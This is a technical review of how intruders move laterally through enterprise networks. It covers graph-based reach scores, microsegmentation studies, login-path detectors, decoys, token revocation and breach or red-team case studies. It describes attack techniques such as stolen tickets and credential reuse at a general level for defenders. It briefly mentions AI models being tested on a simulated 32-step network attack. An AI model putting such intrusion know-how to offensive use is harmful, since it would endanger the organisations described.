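In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) score the whole network and account for what each connection is for. They give every service a pivot potential, a number from 0 to 1 for how easily an intruder can use it to take over the next machine. In their examples, remote desktop has 0.9, an ordinary database port 0.2 and a web port 0.1. Someone with a valid login can take control through remote desktop immediately, whereas a database connection usually gives control of the machine only if the database software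 also has a flaw.

When several services connect machine i to machine j, the method combines them into one weight, W(i, j), the chance that at least one of them works for the intruder. If remote desktop and a database port are both open, the weight is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

The method then fills in a table P of the chance that an intruder who starts on machine i can take over machine j. In the first round, P₁(i, j) is 1 if i may connect directly to j, and 0 if not. Each later round allows one more step:

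Pₖ₊₁(i, j) = 1 − (1 − Pₖ(i, j)) × ∏ₘ (1 − Pₖ(i, m) × W(m, j))

Here Pₖ(i, m) × W(m, j) is the chance of first taking over some machine m and then moving from it to j. The symbol ∏ₘ means that the bracket is multiplied over every possible m, which gives the chance that all these routes fail. Lateral-movement susceptibility is the average over all pairs of different machines:

LMSₖ = (sum of Pₖ(i, j) over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1))

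Tyagi and Murugesan illustrate this with three machines. A web server and an application server may connect to each other, and the application server may also connect to a database, which opens no connections itself. The weights are 0.2 from web server to application server, 0.9 in the other direction, and 0.3 from application server to database.

| Intruder starts on | Chance of taking the web server | Chance of taking the application server | Chance of taking the database |
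|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | – | 1 | 0.3 |
| Application server | 1 | – | 1 |
| Database | 0 | 0 | – |

After two rounds, the three direct connections count as 1. The web server has no direct connection to the database but can reach it through the application server, with a chance of 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. LMS₂ is therefore (1 + 0.3 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/6 = 0.55. If the company closed the connection from the application server to the database, the score would fall to 2/6, or about 0.33. A defender can rank connections by how much the score drops when each one is removed.

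The method treats the first step as certain, even over a service that intruders can seldom exploit, so the web server's connection to the application server counts as 1 although its weight is 0.2. Tyagi and Murugesan don't follow this rule in their second example. They give an intruder on a workstation a 0.02 chance of taking over a database through a web server and a 0.9 chance of taking over a domain controller by remote desktop, but their formula gives 0.2 and 1. Remote desktop is still the connection to close first, but under the formula an intruder is only 5 times as likely to succeed by that route, compared with 45 times in their example.

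A more serious problem begins in the third round, when the formula starts counting the same route again. The web server's chance of reaching the database rises from 0.3 to 0.51 in the third round and 0.66 in the fourth, although no new route has appeared. The third-round figure exceeds the upper limit of 0.3 that the paper claims to prove for that round. With enough rounds, the chance approaches 1 and LMS approaches 0.67, the share of pairs of starting point and target connected by any route, so the weights no longer matter. Recomputing each round from the direct connections, instead of adding to the previous total, would keep the chance at 0.3 here.

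The formula also assumes that routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of moving on through any one of the example company's 10 identity machines. If the routes were independent, the chance of getting through at least one would be about 9.6 per cent. But the machines probably run the same software under the same administrators, so a flaw or password that opens one is likely to open all ten, and the true chance may be close to 1 per cent. Tyagi and Murugesan recognise that stolen credentials cause the same problem, and suggest using only the most promising route when routes depend on each other, which gives a lower bound on the intruder's chance.

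The pivot potentials are judgements, not measurements, and different values would produce a different score. Both authors work for ColorTokens, which sells microsegmentation. Their field evidence comes from one company network, where nearly every machine could reach every other by remote desktop but hardly any could through a medical database service. This supports the sensible advice to restrict remote desktop first, but it does not test the pivot potentials.

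### Two networks before and after microsegmentation

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* applied a set of graph measures to a university network of 300 machines and a life-care organisation's network of 238, and reports improvements of 60 to 90 per cent. One of its four authors worked for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

The "before" figures describe an assumed flat version of each network, not the actual networks. For one measure, which shows an improvement of more than 99 per cent, the researchers also assumed that every machine accepted connections on all 65,535 ports, but hardly any computer listens on more than a few dozen. If the university already had some internal firewalls, microsegmentation changed less than the comparison suggests.

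| Measure | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Average steps between connected machines afterwards (1 before) | 2.14 | 2.17 |
| Fall in pairs connected by a chain of any length | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Microsegmentation removed about 19 in 20 direct connections, but an intruder at the university could still get from one machine to another in 94 per cent of cases, given enough steps. The researchers traced this to shared management services, such as the directory, backup and name lookup, which connect to almost everything. The university had more of these than the life-care organisation. The example company's identity machines have the same effect.

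Each extra step helps the defender, because the intruder has to take over another machine and may fail or be noticed. How much it helps depends on how hard that machine is to take over, which a count of steps does not measure.

For the university, the researchers also had a scan for software flaws, which they fed into a program that works out possible attacks. Microsegmentation cut the number of shortest attack paths from about 1.6 million to 3,455. However, the shortest of these stayed the same length, and the number of paths that short fell by only 26 per cent. An intruder needs just one path, so removing over a million redundant ones matters less than the size of the reduction suggests.

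The number of what the study calls misconfigurations fell by 65 per cent, but this figure partly counts the removed connections again. On one machine the researchers describe in detail, the number dropped from 38 to 3 because microsegmentation removed 35 permitted connections. The machine still had the same four software flaws, and the calculated chance that an intruder could run programs on it fell from 0.8 to 0.64.

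The calculated risk fell by an average of 20 per cent across the university's machines. This is far below the advertised range, but of all the figures it is the closest to what a defender wants to know. It does not account for the tickets left behind when people log in, because the program used only the scan and the firewall rules.

### Counting connections and logins together

Each move in the helpdesk chain needed both a permitted connection and a working login, so a graph of either alone exaggerates reach.

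Suppose the company has adopted its strictest design, and an intruder on a sales laptop has copied the technician's ticket. The firewalls let the laptop connect only to the 20 servers and the 10 identity machines. The technician's account has administrator rights on all 800 laptops and the file server. The intruder can therefore use the ticket to take over only one more machine, the file server, but the server administrator left her session open there.

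| What the count includes | Other machines the intruder can take over in one step |
|---|---|
| Firewall rules only | 30 |
| Technician's administrator rights only | 800 |
| Both | 1 |
| Both, with tiering | 0 |

The zones do most of the work in reducing 800 to 1, and tiering deals with the one that remains.

### Choosing which connections to cut

A score can show that a network is too open without showing what to change. Several programs, such as Heat-ray, look for the few permissions whose removal would most reduce an intruder's reach.

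In *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) draw a line between each user account and each machine it can access. Two machines are one step apart if the same account can access both. To find an intruder's possible reach, a program starts from a few compromised machines and keeps adding every machine one step away until there are no more to add.

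The program reduces this reach by moving a user's access to some machines to a new account. At the example company, the technician might get a separate account for the file server, as she would under tiering. But tiering divides accounts by how sensitive the machines are, whereas this program looks for the divisions that break the most chains.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the divisions. One method scores each user's access to a machine by how much removing it would slow the growth in the number of possible chains as they get longer. The program then selects access for removal, starting with the highest score. The researchers proved that the total score is at least 63 per cent of the best possible for the same number of removals, so the program does not need to try every combination.

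A simpler method did better in the experiment. It finds the machine that the most accounts can access, picks the account among them that can access the most machines, removes that account's access to the machine, and repeats. This targets the busiest machines first, where many chains cross.

Starting with the busiest accounts instead was less effective, because the program moves all the access it removes from an account into a single new account. If it removes access to nearly all of a technician's machines, the new account is almost as dangerous as the old one.

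The experiment used real access records from a large organisation with 5,863 users, 4,474 machines and 8,413 permitted combinations of the two. A simulated intruder started from five random machines. When the program separated 15 per cent of the combinations, about 1,260, the intruder's reach fell to nearly a third of its original level. This method also created the most new accounts, and Chen and colleagues admit that people may be reluctant to manage so many.

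The simulated intruder could use any account with access to a compromised machine, even if the account's owner had not logged in there recently. A real intruder would often have to wait for a login, so the before and after figures for reach are probably both too high. The ratio between them is more believable than either figure.

If the company mainly wants to protect one target, such as its identity machines, it can look for a minimum cut, the smallest or cheapest set of links whose removal leaves no path from the likely starting points to the target. Suppose three chains lead from laptops to the identity machines. Two depend on the technicians' rights on the file server, and the third depends on the nightly backup account. Removing the technicians' rights and restricting the backup account closes all three chains, so the minimum cut has two links. Standard programs can find one quickly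 even in a large graph.

Removing the links in the cut may take away a permission somebody needs. In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Adelaide, Ngo (2026) points out that most methods assume the defender already knows which links administrators will agree to remove. Finding this out takes work for every link, and real directory graphs often have millions of links.

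Ngo proposes a program that shows an administrator one complete attack path at a time and lets them choose a link to remove. For the helpdesk chain, the choices would include the technician's rights on the file server and the server administrator's logins there. The program removes the chosen link, then shows another path that is still open. Heat-ray instead proposed specific changes for the administrator to accept or reject. With Ngo's method, each choice closes at least one path, so enough rounds will close them all, as long as every path has a link the company can do without.

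Choosing questions well saves the administrator time, because some links lie on many paths. But finding the best order in advance belongs to a class of problems with no known fast, exact method. The difficulty would disappear if all the administrator's answers were known beforehand. Ngo therefore offers an exact method for small graphs and faster approximations for large ones.

Another version takes the answer to a question about one link and applies it to every link with the same features. This requires fewer questions, but permissions with the same features can matter differently to the business. For example, one helpdesk group may no longer use its rights on a server, while another group uses the same rights every day.

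Ngo also models graphs in which sessions start and end, because a new login can open a path after the program has run. Ngo uses decoys to catch intruders on paths that the company cannot close. According to a 2025 report by Atkinson that Ngo cites, about 70 per cent of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to Tier 0. The share of accounts with such a path is a useful measure of reach because, unlike segmentedness, it does not improve when a company closes thousands of harmless connections.

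### Checks against real attacks

Dube tested whether sampling accurately estimates the share of open pairs, but not whether that share predicts the damage from an intrusion. Tyagi and Murugesan did not compare their scores with any intrusion, and neither did the study of the university and the life-care organisation. The figures from Powell and Heat-ray are also calculations on graphs.

Chen and colleagues came closest. They tested a related method, which protects selected connections instead of dividing accounts, on what they call actual lateral movement attacks, run on a testbed of nearly 2,000 virtual machines. A script logged in from one compromised machine to four others at the start of the first hour, then from each of those to four others at the start of the next, and so on for eight hours. The recordings contain 2,001 paths.

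Without protection, the script reached nearly every machine. When the researchers protected fewer than 1.5 per cent of the connections, its reach fell to about 10 per cent. An older method had to protect more than 5 per cent to do as well.

The researchers went through the recorded paths and counted each one as stopped if it used a protected connection, but they did not run the attack again with the protections in place. A human intruder who met a closed connection would look for another, so 10 per cent is optimistic. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable, because this way of counting gave both the same advantage.

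Dube also mentions an experiment in which Bredesen and Mujeye simulated an attack on a flat network and on one divided by firewalls. They found that fewer moves succeeded in the divided network. Because the experiment compared only two designs, it cannot show whether a network that scores 0.9 is safer than one that scores 0.8.

To test whether these scores predict how far an intruder gets, researchers would need many organisations' scores from before a breach and the number of machines each then lost. Victims have little reason to publish either figure. Testers who try to cross live networks under agreed rules could collect both without waiting for a breach.

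## Stopping an intruder before the next move

A count of reachable machines measures how far an intruder could get with unlimited time, but somebody may notice the intrusion and end it sooner. A boundary can help by putting machines out of reach, which caps the damage, or by slowing the intruder down, which gives defenders longer to respond.

### Caps and delays

Suppose an intruder takes over one more machine every 30 minutes, and defenders shut the intruder out 6 hours after the break-in. By then the intruder holds 13 machines, counting the first. At one more machine every 3 minutes, the intruder would hold 121. In a closed zone of 10 machines, the intruder holds at most 10 at either speed.

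If each move takes m minutes, defenders respond after T minutes and the zone has Z machines, then

machines held = the smaller of Z and 1 + T/m, with T/m rounded down

Doubling the time each move takes therefore has the same effect as halving the response time. To limit the faster intruder to 13 machines, defenders would have to respond in about 36 minutes instead of 6 hours.

An intruder who attacks from every captured machine at once spreads much faster. If each captured machine takes over one more in every interval, the total doubles each time, and the intruder controls all 1,000 machines at the example company within 10 intervals. That takes 5 hours at the slower pace and 30 minutes at the faster one.

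| Intruder's pace | Machines held after 6 hours, flat network of 1,000 | Machines held after 6 hours, closed zone of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One move every 30 minutes | 13 | 10 |
| One move every 3 minutes | 121 | 10 |
| Doubling every 30 minutes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Doubling every 3 minutes | 1,000 | 10 |

The cap does not protect the 10 machines inside the zone, and few real zones are fully closed. If this one has an opening to the identity service, the cap holds only until the intruder gets through that opening. But an intruder looking for the opening will probably try connections that the firewall blocks, and a laptop that suddenly fills the log with blocked connections is easy to notice. A flat network doesn't block connections between machines, so it doesn't produce this warning.

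### How fast intruders move and how long they stay

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its annual *Global Threat Report* that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025. It describes this as a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the intruder began transferring data out within four minutes of first access.

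These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike's analysts tracked, and the average covers criminals but not state espionage. CrowdStrike sells detection software, and a short breakout time helps to sell it. An intruder who never reached a second machine has no breakout time, so the average leaves out anyone whom a boundary stopped. The average also covers only the first move, so it does not show that intruders go on to reach another machine every half hour.

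Some intruders don't need to move between machines. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, describes a group that tricked employees by phone, took over their single sign-on accounts and copied data from web applications. The group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes.

Mandiant measures dwell time, the period an intruder goes undetected. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get jobs under false identities. Mandiant attributes most of the rise to these long-running cases. In 52 per cent of investigations the organisation first found the evidence itself, up from 43 per cent. The others learned of the intrusion from outside, which can include a ransom demand.

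Mandiant's figures cover only the intrusions it was hired to investigate. A company that stops an intruder within ten minutes seldom needs outside help, so 14 days is probably longer than the typical detection time across all intrusions. But in half of Mandiant's cases the intruder had at least two weeks. Slowing each move by an hour or two would not have helped much in those cases, though a cap would still have applied.

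Criminals have also become quicker at passing access to each other. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and another taking over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant saw such hand-offs in 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since ransomware may follow.

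### Finding unusual login paths

Lateral movement with a stolen credential is hard to detect because it consists of successful logins. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) describe a system that examines sequences of logins instead of each one separately. They tested it at the file-storage company Dropbox.

Hopper reads the records that machines keep of logins from other machines. Each record gives the time, source, destination and account. Hopper also uses the company's inventory, which shows who owns each machine and whether it is a server or an employee's computer. Fifteen months of Dropbox records contained 784 million logins among 2,327 machines. Most were low-risk automation or side effects of how Windows works, such as print jobs. Filtering these out left 3.5 million, with a median of about 4,100 a day.

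An alert for every connection that had not occurred recently would have produced more than 24,000 alerts, too many to investigate individually. Such connections are common because people return from holiday, cover for colleagues or repair machines they seldom use. Hopper instead looks for login paths in which a person switches to an account that is not their own and reaches a machine they cannot access with their own account. In practice, it treats a machine as inaccessible to someone who has not logged in to it recently, for example in the past 30 days.

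A login record does not show who really initiated the login. Hopper therefore looks for logins into the source machine during the previous 24 hours, the longest session Dropbox allowed, and traces the path backwards from those. If the path starts at an employee's computer, Hopper treats the computer's owner as the person who started it.

In the helpdesk chain, the first login with the technician's account comes from a sales representative's laptop, so Hopper records a change of account. If the intruder then uses that account to log in to another laptop, Hopper raises an alert, because the sales representative has never logged in there. The login to the file server might not raise an alert, since she uses that server every day. The alert would then come at the next step, when the intruder reaches the identity service.

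Other paths are ambiguous. Suppose the sales representative and the server administrator both log in to the file server with their own accounts, and the administrator's account then connects from there to an identity machine. The administrator may be doing her job, or an intruder using the sales representative's account may have stolen the administrator's ticket.

For these paths, Hopper calculates a score from three counts over the past month:

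- the number of days on which the rarest login before the change of account occurred
- the same number for the rarest login from the change onwards
- the number of days on which any path connected the first machine to the last

For each count, Hopper finds the share of past paths that were more common, then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 95 per cent of past paths on the first count, 99 per cent on the second and 98 per cent on the third scores 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.92. The company sets a target for the number of alerts per day. If the target is five, Hopper raises an alert when a path's score would place it among the 150 most suspicious of the past 30 days.

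Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5 per cent. Professional testers carried out one attack, and the researchers' own program simulated the other 326. Hopper missed nine attacks because of wrong inventory records. In the other nine it missed, every login followed a route that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days. It raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. The best earlier system would have raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks.

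A team that investigates alerts full time can handle nine false alarms a day, but if the company had one real intrusion a year, the team would investigate about 3,300 false alarms for that one intrusion.

Ho and colleagues counted an attack as detected if any of its logins raised an alert, so the 94.5 per cent detection rate includes attacks that Hopper may have caught only at their last step. Hopper raises an alert only if the path reaches a machine outside the victim's normal access, so the intruder has usually gained something by then. The system also depends on employees having limited rights, as they did at Dropbox, because an intruder never has to change accounts if ordinary ones can open everything.

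Liu and colleagues look for logins with missing steps. For example, a request for a service ticket with no earlier request for a ticket-granting ticket suggests a copied ticket. These checks caught every attack in their tests but raised many false alarms, so their system has a second stage that traces what each suspicious session did on the machines involved. The missing-step check would probably not catch an intruder who used the technician's ticket on the laptop that had requested it.

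### Progress since 2021

Many newer detectors use machine learning to estimate how likely each connection is. *CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) treats a chain of connected machines like a sentence and trains a small language model to fill in machines that have been hidden from it. It then treats connections as suspicious if the model assigns them a low probability.

In tests on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a staged attack, its reported average precision was 0.76, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier system. Average precision is the share of alerts that are genuine, averaged over alert thresholds from strict to loose.

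*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) gives reason to doubt such figures. Larroche re-tested three widely cited detectors on the Los Alamos records. The original tests of the best two had kept only logins that used NTLM, an older Windows authentication protocol that the attackers happened to use. When Larroche kept all remote logins, the average precision of the best detector, Argus, fell from the reported 32.27 per cent to 0.09 per cent.

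The fall is large because attacks are rare. The full test had 702 malicious logins among about 370 million, so a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of ordinary logins would raise about 370,000 false alarms. This problem doesn't show up in another measure, the chance that Argus ranks a random malicious login above a random ordinary one, which would still be about 98 per cent.

Larroche did not re-test CyberGFM, but King and colleagues made some of the same choices. They kept only NTLM logins from the first 14 days and did not reserve the later data for testing. They ran the earlier systems on the same data, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the figure of 0.76.

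Larroche concludes that detecting lateral movement "remains an open problem". Larroche also recognises that the re-test somewhat overstates the difficulty for defenders, because catching a few of an intruder's logins can be enough to uncover the rest. The re-test did not include Hopper, whose results come from one company. The evidence that detection has improved since 2021 is therefore weak.

Commercial services also have to discard nearly everything they flag. CrowdStrike's hunting team examines more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

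### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials raise far fewer false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. The example company could leave a password for a fictitious server administrator on every laptop, where an intruder would look for credentials. The account has no useful rights, and any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. If each laptop has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which laptop the intruder took the password from.

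If a laptop holds the technician's real ticket and three convincing decoys, an intruder who picks one at random has a 75 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. A careful intruder may check when each account last logged in, so the company has to give the decoys a believable login history. Decoys do not help against an intruder who uses only the employee's own session.

### Isolating a machine

When an alarm looks genuine, defenders can isolate the affected machine. Security software on the machine blocks every connection except the one defenders use to examine it. A switch can instead move the machine to a quarantine network, which works even if the intruder has disabled the software. Defenders usually leave the machine running, because a restart would erase evidence from its memory.

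Isolating the sales laptop stops one person's work, but isolating the file server affects the whole company. Automatic isolation therefore makes most sense for laptops and for reliable alarms, such as those from decoys. If every Hopper alert had triggered isolation, Dropbox would have cut off machines about nine times a day because of false alarms, often while administrators were using them.

In a segmented network, defenders can block traffic between the laptops and the file server for an hour and leave mail working. In a flat network, they may have to choose between isolating machines one by one and disconnecting everything.

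Isolating a machine does not disable a stolen identity, so an intruder who has already used the technician's ticket to enter the file server can continue from there.

### Ending sessions and revoking tokens

Changing a stolen password prevents new logins with the old one, but it may not end access that the intruder already has. Many systems check only whether a ticket or token is genuine and unexpired, not whether the password has changed since the login.

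In Active Directory, the directory's own key protects the technician's ticket-granting ticket. After she has logged in, the ticket does not depend on her password, so it can outlast a password change. Disabling her account works better than changing her password because, once the ticket-granting ticket is about 20 minutes old, the directory checks that the account is still active before issuing service tickets. Service tickets the intruder already holds can still work until they expire, so defenders also have to close open sessions on the servers.

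| What the intruder holds | After a password change | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Stops working for new logins | The password change |
| Ticket-granting ticket | Can keep working | Disabling the account, or expiry |
| Session in a web application | Depends on the application | Ending the session in that application |
| Short-lived access token | Often works until it expires | Expiry, or an application that checks for revoked tokens |
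| Long-lived token that obtains new ones | Depends on the provider | Revoking the token |
| Permission given to an outside application | Often remains | Withdrawing the permission |

In device code phishing, the victim completes a genuine login that gives the intruder a token without revealing the password. CrowdStrike reports that monthly attempts rose fifteenfold over six months.

Defenders should isolate the compromised machine, disable the account and revoke its sessions and tokens before the technician sets a new password on a clean computer. If she sets it on a machine that the intruder controls, the intruder can capture it. Defenders also need to look for accounts and permissions that the intruder added.

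An intruder who controlled the identity service may have copied the key that protects its tickets, and could use it to forge tickets. Defenders then have to replace the key twice, because the directory also accepts tickets made with the previous key.

### Automated attackers

Automation can speed up an intruder's moves, but the evidence from 2025 does not show that it caused most intrusions. CrowdStrike reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89 per cent that year. Kutscher does not see the breaches of 2025 as a direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures.

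Both can be right. One criminal group that CrowdStrike tracks used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials faster, but the scripts only help if the machine holds credentials to steal. CrowdStrike also doesn't give the number of attacks its percentage was calculated from.

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. If each step took 30 minutes, the attack would take 16 hours, and defenders who responded after 6 hours would interrupt it after step 12. If each step took 3 minutes, the attack would finish in 96 minutes, before those defenders responded. These step times are assumptions, not the institute's results. Success in the simulation is also weaker evidence that a model could attack a defended company if nobody in the simulation is trying to stop it.

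Legitimate AI agents also make detection harder. CrowdStrike says AI agents now trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the rate people do. Most of these leads turn out not to be attacks, but defenders still have to separate malicious programs from a growing amount of harmless automated activity. Hopper is also designed to catch intruders who log in by hand, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that malware waiting on a shared server could evade it.

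### Impossible or merely tedious

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that monitoring has to account for attacks that succeed through persistence instead of exploiting a flaw. Anthropic sells AI models and a security product, but the concern is reasonable, because a program can repeat a tedious task thousands of times. Defenders should therefore prefer controls that make an attack impossible over those that only make it tedious.

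Applied strictly, this test needs a named attack, because hardly any control stops every attack.

| Control | What it makes impossible, if it works correctly | What it leaves open or only delays |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall in front of the payroll server | A direct connection from a sales laptop | Routes through machines the firewall admits |
| One-way gateway | Sending commands into the plant over the link | Malicious software on removable drives |
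| Tiering | Administering a server with the technician's laptop account | Flaws in the server's software |
| Session tied to a device | Using a copied cookie elsewhere after the site's next check | Acting through the employee's own browser |
| Short-lived credentials | Using a copy after it expires | Anything the intruder can do before then |
| Extra steps between machines | Nothing | The whole attack |
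| Login monitoring and decoys | Nothing | Everything, until someone responds |

The controls in the first four rows pass for the attacks in the middle column. Short-lived credentials pass only if the thief is too slow to use them before they expire. Extra steps and monitoring fail, but without them a company would have no chance to catch an intruder who got around the other controls. If each move has an independent 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on, an intruder who needs four moves has a 34 per cent chance of being caught. The chances may not be independent, because an intruder who knows how to avoid the alarm once may well avoid it every time.

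How much a delay slows an automated intruder depends on its cause. A confusing network slows a person more than a program that can search it quickly, but a program cannot shorten a wait for someone else to act, such as an administrator logging in or a colleague approving a request. If every move required an approval that took 27 minutes, an intruder who otherwise needed 3 minutes a move would be back to one move every 30 minutes. After 6 hours, that intruder would hold 13 machines instead of 121, and the approver would have had 12 chances to refuse.

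## What breaches and test intrusions show

Published accounts of breaches rarely include the victim's firewall rules or permissions, but some give enough detail to show which boundary an intruder crossed, and occasionally one that stopped the intruder. Test intrusions are more informative, because the testers record each step and can often explain what stopped them.

### Malware in a flat network

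In June 2017, the NotPetya malware got into companies through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread from machine to machine without a human operator, partly through a flaw in Windows file sharing and partly with credentials stolen from the memory of infected machines.

According to Gate 15's *Digital Firebreaks*, the shipping company Maersk had a flat network, and malware infected 45,000 laptops and thousands of applications within hours. Maersk had to reinstall its entire IT infrastructure.

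Gate 15, a consultancy, uses the case to argue that segmentation is critical for containing ransomware. The argument is reasonable, but a few large zones might have helped less than Gate 15 suggests. NotPetya could travel over the file-sharing port, so it might still have spread between zones through a file server that every zone could reach.

### One stolen login at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a US company owned by UnitedHealth, processes 15 billion healthcare transactions a year, according to SC Media's *Change Healthcare incident caused by compromised Citrix credentials*. On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to desktops. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the portal did not have a second login factor (Witty, 2024), although ArcaMax reports that UnitedHealth's policy required one throughout the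 company.

The criminals then moved laterally in what Witty called "more sophisticated ways", copied data, and deployed ransomware nine days after the first login. Siddiqui (2024) reported for Reuters that UnitedHealth did not yet know how they had got in, so it immediately cut its connections to Change's data centres to prevent further infection. ITPro's *Citrix vulnerability behind Change Healthcare cyber attack, CEO claims* reports the company's claim that the criminals did not get into any external environments.

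The attack disrupted American healthcare for weeks, and UnitedHealth reportedly paid a $22 million ransom. The American Hospital Association (2024) called it the most significant and consequential cyberattack in US healthcare history.

Witty did not explain which boundaries the criminals met inside Change or how they got past them, so his testimony is better evidence for requiring a second factor on every portal than for segmentation. Change may have had internal zones that the criminals crossed with valid logins, since nine days is plenty of time to collect logins.

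Cutting off the data centres was an emergency form of segmentation. It may have helped protect systems outside Change, if the company's claim is right, but it also interrupted legitimate traffic. If UnitedHealth had been able to isolate smaller parts of Change, it might have kept more services running.

### Tokens held by a supplier

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many Salesloft customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to those records.

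Intruders stole these tokens from Salesloft, along with the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones, according to The Hacker News (2025). From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, they used the tokens to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. The chatbot did not cause the theft, and the intruders did not need to manipulate it once they had its tokens.

The requests went straight to Salesforce, so even the example company's strictest design would have made no difference. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google found the intruders did not use any flaw in Salesforce's platform. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned the data they gave access to.

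Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders also targeted tokens for other services connected to Drift, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025). Wiz reports that they opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect it to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens. Krebs on Security notes that the announcement gave no sign that anyone had already stolen the tokens. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August, 18 days after it began. A customer that relied on these warnings could not have stopped the theft in time.

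Customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift less access. A chatbot that only adds new sales contacts doesn't need permission to read every customer record. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's network addresses would also have blocked a thief using them elsewhere, though not one working from inside Drift's systems.

Salesforce and Salesloft eventually revoked the Drift tokens, and Google disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. Those measures cut off access for many organisations at once. But customers still had to replace the credentials for every other outside application connected to their Drift accounts.

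### A partly contained intrusion at MITRE

MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of attack methods cited at the start, suffered an intrusion that began in December 2023. The intruders exploited two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product. MITRE (2024) reports that they took over the sessions of logged-in users, which let them bypass the second authentication factor and reach the systems that ran MITRE's virtual machines.

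From there they tried to reach other machines with valid accounts, using remote desktop and SSH, a protocol for running commands on another machine. Security Affairs reports that they also gained access to the server that managed the virtual machines and used it to create some of their own. Attackers can hide in such machines because defenders who check only the virtual machines they know about will miss them.

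The intruders copied data, but MITRE said they had not affected its core enterprise network or its partners' systems. The case is a rare published example of an intrusion that spread within one environment and apparently stopped there. But MITRE made the statement while it was still investigating what information the intruders had obtained, and it is unclear whether a boundary blocked them or they never tried to reach the enterprise network.

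### How far CISA's testers got

In 2023 and 2024, CISA published accounts of three red-team assessments, in which testers imitate an intruder, at organisations it did not name. In the first, at a large critical infrastructure organisation with mature security, the testers gained lasting access and moved between several geographically separate sites (CISA, 2023). Distance between sites does little to stop an intruder if the network connects them.

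The second assessment took place at a US federal agency in 2023 and lasted about eight months (CISA, 2024). The testers first broke into a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months.

CISA reports that the testers found old backup files, readable by any user, on one of the Solaris servers. The files contained the hash of a privileged service account's password, which was weak enough to crack quickly. Most of the Solaris servers had the same local accounts, so the password worked on many of them. The testers then captured the password of an account that a security scanner used when checking each server for flaws. That account gave them full control of the Solaris zone, and they kept access to sensitive applications and databases for months.

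The intruders could not get from there into the agency's Windows network because they had no credentials for it. They got in separately through one employee's workstation, using a phishing message. They then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. It included passwords for administrators' service accounts that had not been changed in over eight years.

The testers used these accounts to reach the servers that managed other Windows machines, and then one of the guarded hosts that administrators used. When a domain administrator logged in to that host, the testers stole the session token and used it to take over the whole domain. They also used the agency's trust relationships with other federal organisations to break into a machine at one of them.

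When CISA notified the agency's security team five months into the assessment, the team did not appear to be investigating any of this. Some Solaris administrators had spent weeks looking into the strange traffic but had not told the security team.

CISA (2024) published the third assessment in November 2024, after about three months of testing at a critical infrastructure organisation that had requested it. The testers found a web shell on a web server in the organisation's DMZ. A web shell is a hidden page for running commands on a web server, and this one was left over from an earlier security test.

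CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test intrusion in which one server could open shared storage holding the personal folders of hundreds of Linux users. The organisation had turned off one of the storage system's default protections to support a few old systems, so anyone who controlled a single connected server could read every file. The testers took 61 private login keys and a working password for the Windows domain. Within a week they had moved to several Linux servers, and after about two weeks they controlled the Windows domain.

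The barriers that the testers met at these last two organisations had mixed results:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separate credentials for Solaris and Windows | Kept the testers out of Windows until they stole Windows credentials another way |
| Identity system that blocked copied hashes and tickets | Slowed the testers, who used accounts outside the system and other people's open sessions |
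| Separate guarded hosts for some administrators | Failed because server and domain administrators sometimes shared one |
| Firewall for web applications | Left the known flaw open because the security team had it in monitoring mode only |
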